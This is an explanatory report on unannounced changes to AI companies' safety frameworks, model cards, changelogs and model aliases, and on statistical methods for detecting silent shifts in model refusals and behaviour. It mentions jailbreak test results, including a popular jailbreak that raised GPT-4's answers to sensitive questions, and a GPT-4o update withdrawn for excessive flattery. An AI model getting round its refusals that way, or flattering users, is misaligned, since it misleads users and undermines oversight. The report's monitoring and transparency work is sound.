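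Meta's old and new rules are more similar in full than they appear in the table. Under the old framework, Meta could not release a high-risk model and had to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new one allows release only if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to that level. Zhu marks the change as mixed and counts it as weakened. Meta's changelog quotes both the old and new labels, which makes it one of the clearest disclosures in the study.

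### How reliable the coding is

Zhu used Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to code all 710 rows in the first round, then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model later coded the rows three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of the new codes differed from the existing ones. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. Zhu was the only human coder, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation.

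Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the main result, so its models helped judge their own maker, as in Lin and colleagues' study of leaked prompts. The results show no obvious favouritism. The strict rate was 62 per cent for Anthropic and 66 per cent for the other companies, but 88 per cent of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 67 per cent for the other companies. Nobody can rule out bias without knowing the correct figures, but a few human coders could check a sample.

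The coders agreed much more on whether a change was material than on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the fifty-row sample, the two extra models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes for materiality. For the three grades of announcement they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate depends on that distinction, but it was only slightly lower under the models' codes, at 52 and 55 per cent, than under Zhu's, at 58 per cent.

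The coding can be generous in counting a change as announced. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure them by other means, and version 3.0 dropped that promise. Zhu first graded this change as partly announced, then regraded it as announced because the announcement described more realistic commitments in general terms. Someone who read only the announcement would not have learned that the promise was gone.

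The lenient rate was much less stable than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the strict rate fell from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent because Zhu moved more than 80 changes from silent to partly announced. A journalist using the earlier lenient rate would have reported that companies said nothing about more than half of their changes. The final line between silent and partly announced may be easier to apply, since the two extra models agreed with Zhu on whether a change was silent in 94 per cent of the cases they checked.

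Both rates also depend on how finely a researcher splits the commitments. If five of a revision's ten material changes are silent, the rate is 50 per cent. A researcher who counts one of those silent changes as three would get seven out of twelve, or 58 per cent. Zhu tested this by grouping changes by section of the document and counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. When a section instead counted as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58 per cent.

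A short excerpt can also make a change look bigger than it was. One of Zhu's leading examples of a silent weakening is in Anthropic's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0. Zhu's note says that a commitment to pause became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training, and neither changelog entry after version 2.0 mentions adding one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes elements of the first policy as continuing through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The commitment probably became narrower, which supports Zhu's code of "weakened", but the note reads as if the pause had been removed.

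### A narrower comparison of xAI and Google DeepMind

Counting changes gives a longer gap between reviews the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause. One way to weight changes differently is to score a framework before and after a revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see which edits lowered a score.

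In February 2025, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also weakened a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". These edits lowered xAI's scores for outside verification and information sharing.

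Stelling and colleagues list five changes in Google DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to 3.0. The company made its danger thresholds less precise and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It no longer specified what it would monitor after a release, and it made updates to its safety arguments optional. It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

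Zhu found many more changes in the same documents. Of the 34 material changes in the xAI revision, 10 strengthened the framework and 7 were additions. Of the 32 in the Google DeepMind revision, 7 strengthened the framework and 8 were additions. Stelling and colleagues' tables list only changes that reduced a score, so they cannot show whether a framework became weaker overall. The tables are more useful for understanding why a particular change matters.

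Agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation, because Zhu used several of Stelling and colleagues' examples to calibrate the coding. The studies also matched one xAI commitment to different passages. Stelling and colleagues compared the February promise of external testing with the August sentence about giving red teams unredacted publications. Zhu treated that sentence as a separate disclosure commitment and matched the testing promise to another passage. Both studies conclude that xAI weakened the promise, but such matching choices affect how many changes a researcher counts.

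Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as an example of a more transparent revision, because Anthropic published "extensive public reasoning" for it. Zhu found that Anthropic had not fully identified 58 of the 86 material changes in that version. Both can be true, since a company can explain at length why it rewrote a policy without listing everything it changed.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a lower score may not reflect any change in internal practice, but it does leave outsiders with less to hold the company to.

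### Two false alarms

In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, made in 2023, to define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but its policy didn't define ASL-4, and its version-history page didn't clearly say that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Obsolete later corrected the article to say that a redline linked from that page discussed the change.

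In the changelog inside version 2.2, Anthropic wrote under 31 March 2025 that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". The web page's entry for the same date mentions only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider the capability thresholds whenever Anthropic upgrades its safeguards. A researcher using Zhu's rules would call the change announced after reading the changelog, but not after reading the web page alone. Asking the company did not settle the matter either, because its spokesperson pointed the reporter to the October 2024 revision.

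Part of the story was still true after the correction. Anthropic had dropped the promise less than two months before it released the model the promise would have applied to. The original promise covered both capability thresholds and tests to give early warning of them, but the policy in force in May 2025 had only the thresholds. It would have been accurate to report that Anthropic had dropped a promise and disclosed this in its changelog but not in its web summary.

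The second false alarm came that autumn, when posts on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT was no longer allowed to give medical or legal advice. OpenAI's usage policies, updated on 29 October 2025, banned tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. People who saw this text after the update assumed the rule was new.

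PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots from March 2025 that already contain the restriction. OpenAI had merged several policy documents into one, and according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025), the update was meant to "reflect a universal set of policies" across its products and services. The saved copy of that page has a print date of 10/3/25, which is earlier than the October entry it contains, whether it means 3 October or 10 March. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* quotes the same changelog entry, so the wording is probably reliable even if the date is not.

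OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, said that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour was unchanged (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*). The first claim may be slightly too broad. PPC Land reports that the restrictions were identical in March, while Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes a change in wording. Merging the documents could also have widened a rule's scope from some products to all of them. Checking this would require the full text of every document that OpenAI merged.

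Some lawyers celebrated the supposed ban on legal advice, but they could have tested it by asking ChatGPT to draft a contract. Bloomberg Government reported on 17 November that ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked.

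## Tying model cards and changelogs to the model being served

Companies report test results in their model cards, so two successive cards can differ because the model changed or because the company changed the tests. A card can also describe the tested model accurately while customers are using a different one.

### Separating a changed score from a changed test

To compare two model cards, a researcher first lists the tests in each and marks which ones the company added, dropped, renamed or rescaled. The researcher then looks for a model that the company scored in both cards. That model should get about the same result on the same test, so a large difference suggests that the test changed.

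Two of OpenAI's system card addenda are useful here. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, launched on 15 August and 3 October. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days later, scores both versions again alongside the new GPT-5.1 models.

Each card has 13 categories of disallowed content, but the categories differ. In the November card, OpenAI had one category for hate instead of two, added one for violence, and renamed "sexual/exploitative" to "sexual", which may mean that this category now covered more.

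The November card has no results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The 3 October model's accuracy on it was 44 per cent, down from its predecessor's 46 per cent. Outsiders therefore can't see whether GPT-5.1 regained the lost accuracy, though OpenAI may still have run the test.

The scores below show the share of answers that an automated grader did not judge to break OpenAI's policy, so higher is better.

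| Test | 15 August model, October card | 15 August model, November card | 3 October model, October card | 3 October model, November card | GPT-5.1 Instant, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Sexual content | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
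| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.926 to 0.967 | 0.683 | 0.957 to 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

Someone who took each model's score from the card that introduced it would conclude that GPT-5.1 Instant was worse than the 3 October model on self-harm intent, because 0.909 is lower than 0.933. But in the November card, where OpenAI compared the two directly, GPT-5.1 Instant did better. The apparent change has two parts:

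apparent change = difference between the models in the new card + change in the old model's score between cards

−0.024 = (0.909 − 0.893) + (0.893 − 0.933) = 0.016 − 0.040

For sexual content, the mistake would have the opposite effect, making a decline look like a small improvement. The score would appear to rise from 0.910 to 0.917, but the November card shows a fall from 0.951.

Even the gap between the two older models differs between cards. In its October card, OpenAI reported that the 3 October update had raised the self-harm intent score by 0.059, but in the November card both models scored 0.893.

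OpenAI doesn't explain in the November card why the old models' scores changed, and it gives no sample sizes in either card. Its image tests give a rough idea of normal variation. Across six categories and both older models, no image score changed by more than 0.019, although scores so close to 1 have little room to vary. The personal data scores changed by about 0.09, which is harder to explain by chance.

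All five models in the November card scored either 0.966 or 1.000 on personal data, which is what a test of 29 conversations would produce with one failure or none. No number of passes out of 29 gives October's 0.876 or 0.908, so the scores may have changed because OpenAI replaced the test cases.

The evidence is clearest for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In October OpenAI gave the 15 August model four scores, one for each group of harms, and the lowest was 0.926. In November it gave the same model a single score of 0.683. No average of the four October scores could be that low, so OpenAI must have changed part of the test, such as the jailbreaks, the harmful requests or the grader. OpenAI builds this test from examples in its disallowed-content tests, so harder examples alone would lower the score.

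Companies sometimes announce that they will drop a test. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing an older set of disallowed requests because recent models handled them almost perfectly. Neither autumn card includes that set.

In the same card, OpenAI warned that its scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from the scores published at launch. So a researcher can't assume that the same model name in two cards refers to the same version. The autumn cards largely avoid this problem by including dates in their labels.

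A gap in model numbers doesn't necessarily mean a card is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that it compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

### Edits made after publication

Anthropic recorded a later edit in its card for Claude Opus 4.8, as it had for Opus 4.6. The card is dated 28 May 2026. On 3 June, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section and noted the change in the card's changelog. The phrase probably describes a test's settings. If so, anyone who repeated the test from the original file would have used the wrong limit.

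Automated trackers can find such edits, but they also find many differences that don't matter. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' documents and records changes to them, compared copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 card from 8 and 14 July 2026. It counted 251 modified sentences but found no apparent change to the safety findings. Most differences were in spacing, punctuation and page layout. The newer copy also had a changelog with an update dated 10 July.

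A tracker's summary can mistake a routine website change for a change to safety information. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and added information about safeguards in the API the next day, with a note on the page. ConductAtlas later recorded another change to that page and described it as removing references to past security incidents. But the altered text runs into the page's "Keep reading" list, so the website was probably recommending different articles.

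ConductAtlas has withdrawn at least one such record. It had reported a change to the GPT-5 card in August 2026, but an improved text extractor extracted the same text from both captures (ConductAtlas, *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor*, 2026).

Edits without a note are easier to miss. The gpt-5 entry in OpenAI's list of models due for retirement has a notice date of 11 June 2026 and recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the replacement. OpenAI did not release that model until 29 September, so it must have edited the entry later and kept the old date. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, preserves an earlier version that recommended gpt-5.5. This edit is harmless, but a similar edit to a safety notice would be just as easy to miss.

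### Whether outsiders can match a card to a product

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well companies connect their safety documents to the models they serve. They applied the 29 questions in their Silent Updates Scorecard to nine companies that sell access to their own models, and asked four other questions about seven hosts, which run models on their servers for customers.

One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody scored the companies a second time, so the study can't show how often two raters would agree.

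The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37, with scores from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it got a slightly higher percentage of its possible points than OpenAI. Meta's API was closed to the general public for parts of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

The total is a poor guide to disclosure about safeguards because it also covers matters such as how much notice customers get before a model's retirement. Questions with numerical answers can earn up to three points, while naming the exact model tested earns only one. The answers to individual questions are more informative:

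| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

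Abraham and Bucknall write that "four of nine" companies document changes in the behaviour of existing models, but they give the score beside it as 3/9, so the correct number is uncertain.

Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall consider even this only a partial success. Anthropic says in its Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they may not describe the model that customers use.

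The zero in the last row depends on a strict standard. According to the study's scoring notes, a company gets credit if an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a particular safety evaluation. Anthropic's fixed identifiers and its statement about the final snapshot arguably meet that test. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because the company itself supplies the identifier, and outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match the ones it tested. The zero means that no company offers independent proof of the connection, although Anthropic says there is one.

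OpenAI's changelog shows how uneven the records can be. On 25 September 2026, the company reported fixing a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. The entry records what changed and when, but the model names stayed the same, so a test of image understanding from the models' first three days may no longer describe them.

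By contrast, OpenAI described no change in behaviour when it updated chat-latest three times between June and October 2026, as with the November update. It also changed which model the name pointed to, from the latest Instant model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August.

OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra, so customers who want a fixed version of the model may not find one either.

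### Following GPT-5 from its card to the product

OpenAI published detailed safety results for GPT-5, but an outsider who tries to connect them to the product runs into several gaps.

The first gap is that OpenAI's launch card and its API use different model names. The card focuses on gpt-5-main, a fast model, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower one that reasons before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the model's API reference page, lists the alias gpt-5 and one snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an auditor can't determine which snapshot produced the results in the card.

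An outsider can still make a good guess about which snapshot OpenAI tested as gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* explains that GPT-5 in the API is the reasoning model from ChatGPT, and the reference page lists only one dated snapshot of it. That snapshot is probably the one OpenAI tested, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the card.

The connection is much weaker for gpt-5-main. Its counterpart in the API was gpt-5-chat-latest, which has no dated snapshot. OpenAI published the launch card on 7 August 2025 and launched another version of ChatGPT's default model on 15 August, so the card's results for gpt-5-main described the default model for about eight days at most. The two versions' jailbreak scores differed by no more than 0.013, but this doesn't show that they behaved alike in other ways.

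OpenAI replaced the default model again on 3 October and published the new model's safety scores 24 days later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, gpt-5-chat-latest points to "the GPT-5 snapshot previously used in ChatGPT", which could mean any of these versions.

In ChatGPT, a router adds another uncertainty by deciding whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers each question. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question could start going to a different model even if OpenAI had changed neither one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, argues that OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 makes it unclear what counts as the model.

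The usage policy is also hard to tie to a model snapshot, because it can change while the snapshot stays the same. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies lists revisions on 29 January and 29 October 2025, so the January revision was in force when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) records another revision, effective 20 November 2026. Customers could therefore have used the August 2025 snapshot under at least three versions of the policy.

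Policy changes could also affect the safety scores. OpenAI's grader checks answers against the "relevant OpenAI policy", but the card doesn't include the policy's version. If OpenAI made the policy stricter and graded the same answers again, the score could fall without any change in the model.

Outsiders are also losing the chance to test these models. OpenAI shut down GPT-5 Chat in the API on 23 July 2026, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, and it plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December. Microsoft's Azure service may keep that snapshot until 5 February 2027, according to an AI-generated answer on Microsoft's support forum, *clarification on oai model expiration date* (2026). But Azure filters content by default in ways that OpenAI's API does not, according to Abraham and Bucknall, so a test there might measure Azure's filters as well as the model.

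### One name for ten releases

An alias can hide a long series of model replacements. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. The intervals between releases ranged from 7 to 150 days.

If a company had built a customer-service bot on deepseek-chat in May 2024 and tested its safety once, the bot would have been running on the tenth release by December 2025, even if the company had never edited its own code. If the security engineer had sent the exploit request to deepseek-chat on 25 August and again on 1 October 2025, the first answer would have come from DeepSeek-V3.1 and the second from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was in use for one week between those dates.

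DeepSeek recorded each replacement with a date, so a researcher who saved the date of a test can look up which version they tested. The log's ten entries describe improvements in areas such as coding, mathematics and writing, but none mentions refusals or safety tests.

The log also has at least one error. In its entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces DeepSeek-R1 under the name deepseek-reasoner but tells customers that this name gives them DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek probably copied that sentence from the previous entry.

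DeepSeek has also replaced models behind names that contain a version number. On 31 July 2026, it updated the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, keeping the architecture and size but repeating the post-training, the later stage of training in which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. Since 10 September, it has sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the newer V4.1 Flash as a temporary measure.

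The same model can also have different safeguards in DeepSeek's app and its API. In November 2026, DeepSeek gave API customers an optional safety check that reviews the model's inputs and outputs. DeepSeek described safety as one of the components that work with the model in its app. An API customer who leaves the check off could get an answer that the app would block.

### Identifying a deployment by its contents

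The hosting service Replicate already uses a more reliable kind of identifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that it labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with the test results, and a customer can later use it to request the same deployment.

Abraham and Bucknall say this lets an evaluator verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. That is true only if Replicate runs the files the hash identifies. The customer sees the hash and the model's answers but can't inspect the server. Abraham and Bucknall raise the same objection to the identifiers of closed models. A hash makes an accidental or routine substitution much easier to notice, but it can't rule out a dishonest host.

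A hash also covers only what went into it. Editing a system prompt inside the package changes the hash, but the host can change any instructions or filters it adds outside the package without affecting the hash. A package that sends requests to another company's model could likewise keep its hash after that company replaced the model.

Hosts that start from the same weights can still serve models that answer differently, because they often use quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same model without disclosing its precision.

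Companies with closed models could adopt a similar system without publishing their weights. OpenAI, for example, could list separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules in a model card, then return the current hashes with every answer. If only a filter's hash changed, a customer would know which safeguard to ask about. The hash would not show whether the filter had become stricter or looser, so the customer would still have to compare responses from before and after the change.

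A published hash of the system prompt would also help verify leaks. If a leaked copy produced the same hash, it would almost certainly be exact and complete. A mismatch would be much weaker evidence against a copy, because a single missing space would change the hash. The company would have to compute the hash before the product filled in details such as the date, and anyone checking a leaked copy would first have to restore the original placeholders.

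## Testing for unannounced changes in a model's behaviour

A company's documents and its model's behaviour can change independently, so researchers also have to test the model itself. In 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went unnoticed for weeks (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

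Two answers are too few to show a change, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses the security engineer's request half the time. Someone who asks once in August and once in October then has a one-in-four chance of getting a refusal followed by help, even if the company changed nothing.

Complaints from many users are a good reason to start testing a model, but they don't establish that it has changed. Those about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 turned out to have three real causes. Other complaints are harder to interpret. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports a poll by the technology site Android Authority that drew more than 1,200 votes. Over 60 per cent of respondents said that Google's Gemini had become worse in recent months. The voters were readers who chose to take part, and the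 poll didn't compare old answers with new ones. Gemini may have declined, or its users may have started asking harder questions or expecting more.

### Running the same test on different dates

The basic method is to send a fixed set of prompts to the model on dates chosen in advance, repeating each prompt several times. The researcher keeps the settings the same, including the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They also send the prompts to a control, such as a downloadable model on their own computer. The control's weights can't change, so if its measured refusal rate changes by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the researcher's software or grading.

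Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a public monitor called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues, such as the death penalty, and records which pages they refuse. The researchers saved one version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia wouldn't alter the test. A round takes about ten days, so the two requests that reveal a change can be up to 24 days apart.

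The monitor detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I can't repeat", which Dai and colleagues compiled from each model's first round of answers. If a company later trained its model to refuse in different words, the monitor would miss those refusals and the refusal rate would appear to fall. One reason to keep every answer in full is that a researcher who notices the problem can regrade all the old answers.

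Decisions about what to count can affect the results more than any change in the model. GPT-4.1 refused 166 times in its first round, or on about 5.3 per cent of the pages, but 103 of those refusals cited the length of the text. Excluding them lowers the rate to 2.0 per cent. From 15 August 2025, Dai and colleagues shortened such texts and tried again, so a drop in refusals around that date could come from the new procedure.

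Saved outputs can also help to date a model. Dai and colleagues had outputs that an earlier study had collected from OpenAI's moderation filter. They sent the same inputs to an older version of the filter that OpenAI still offered and got matching outputs, so they labelled the older version's results "July 2024".

### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of borderline questions about hacking, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 15 per cent. The researcher accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is called the test's power. The number of prompts needed on each date is

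n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent figures.

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Sending 68 prompts ten times each produces 680 answers, but if the model always refuses the same few prompts, the repeats add almost no information.

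Researchers usually need fewer prompts if they use the same ones on both dates, because each prompt is compared with itself. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent because 6 per cent of the prompts go from an answer to a refusal and 1 per cent go the other way. Detecting that rise takes only about 220 prompts. However, the result applies most directly to those prompts, which may not represent what other people ask.

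Testing every week raises the number of prompts needed. With 52 independent comparisons a year at the 5 per cent level, a researcher should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 93 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. Keeping the same power then takes about 1,500 new prompts a week. An alternative that takes fewer prompts is to treat the first alarm as provisional and repeat the test before publishing.

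| Situation, for a rise from 10% to 15% | Prompts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| New prompts on each date, one comparison | 683 |
| Same prompts on both dates, 7% change outcome | About 220 |
| New prompts, 52 comparisons a year | About 1,500 |
| New prompts, but the change reaches only a fifth of requests | About 14,700 |

In the last row, a company tries a stricter safeguard on some of its traffic, and the overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 per cent.

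Small categories make AI Watchman's most interesting findings hard to assess. Dai and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 refused substantially more material about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. But the monitor's table for GPT-5 on criminal justice has only 40 entries, so one extra refusal there would raise the rate by 2.5 percentage points. With 52 categories, many of them small, a few will jump by chance in most rounds. Dai and colleagues present the findings as starting points for further investigation, which seems right. The obvious next step would be to test several hundred new prompts about Israel or abortion medication.

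How often to test depends on how quickly the system changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimates how fast one firm's AI agent drifted in ways that the firm's change log didn't explain. About five weeks after the last test, uncertainty about the agent had grown as large as the biggest shift observed after any of the firm's updates. The five-week estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of one to 21 weeks. Logged changes don't need a schedule, since a researcher can test after each one.

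### What ChatGPT's early drift showed

A refusal rate can stay at 10 per cent while the model refuses entirely different requests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, therefore recommends measuring how many prompts change outcome between versions:

drift = prompts with a different outcome ÷ all prompts

If a model refuses ten out of 100 prompts in August and ten different ones in October, its refusal rate is unchanged, but its drift is 20 per cent because the outcome changed for 20 prompts. The drift figure doesn't capture changes in how a model answers, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, because the outcome is still recorded as "answered". *RADE* also recommends using a fresh set of prompts alongside the fixed one.

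Some drift is randomness, so the researcher also needs to know how much one version's answers vary between runs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On a survey of opinion questions, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between versions. When each version was run twice, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so most of the 27 per cent was a real difference between versions.

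Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. Detecting a fall that large takes only about 65 prompts per version, so the sample was big enough. GPT-3.5 went from 2 answers to 8, which is much weaker evidence of a change. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to each question, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent in March and 31 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them.

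The study became famous mainly for suggesting that GPT-4 was getting worse. The share of its programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent in the June version, which had started putting formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version scored 70 per cent, up from 52 per cent for the earlier version. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the original comparison had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful. It also argued that people who read the study as proof of decline had confused behaviour, which companies adjust often, with capability, which is expensive to change. The study's results were consistent with a change in behaviour alone.

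The article's second objection concerned a test in which the models had to decide whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. The article reported a test on 500 non-primes, in which the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own and still found that accuracy fell, from 84 to 51 per cent. Differences between the two sets of non-primes may explain the disagreement. The article excluded numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all non-primes in a range, about half of which are even and therefore easy to identify as non-prime.

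The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less for safeguards, since a refusal is a behaviour. But the formatting problem still applies fully, because a refusal test that searches for certain phrases can indicate a policy change when only the wording of the apology has changed.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so their study shows how much versions can differ but not that OpenAI changed a model behind a fixed name. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to continuous monitoring by recording ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every day or every month.

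### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A refusal test can detect only the kind of change it measures. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The researcher collects several answers to each prompt on two dates, then measures how similar the answers to the same prompt are within each date and between the dates. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test combines the averages into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

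MMD = similarity within August + similarity within October − 2 × similarity between August and October

In an invented example, two August answers match at 12 positions on average, as do two October answers, but an August and an October answer match at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and its expected value would be zero if the model hadn't changed. To test whether chance could explain the 6, the researcher shuffles the answers between the two dates many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

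Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. It could also detect further training on computer code, even though none of the prompts involved code. A general test might therefore detect new safety training without asking dangerous questions, but it wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing more.

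The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. All 31 offered versions of Meta's Llama, so they could compare the answers with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed. Perplexity's failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

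Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and states that the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

Passing the test does not prove that nothing changed, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns of this limit. The study used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models, and found that the GPT-5 sold by one of them differed from OpenAI's.

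### Cheaper monitors

Gao and colleagues' method is expensive for checking many models every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which measure how likely the model was to choose each one. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared their averages over many requests.

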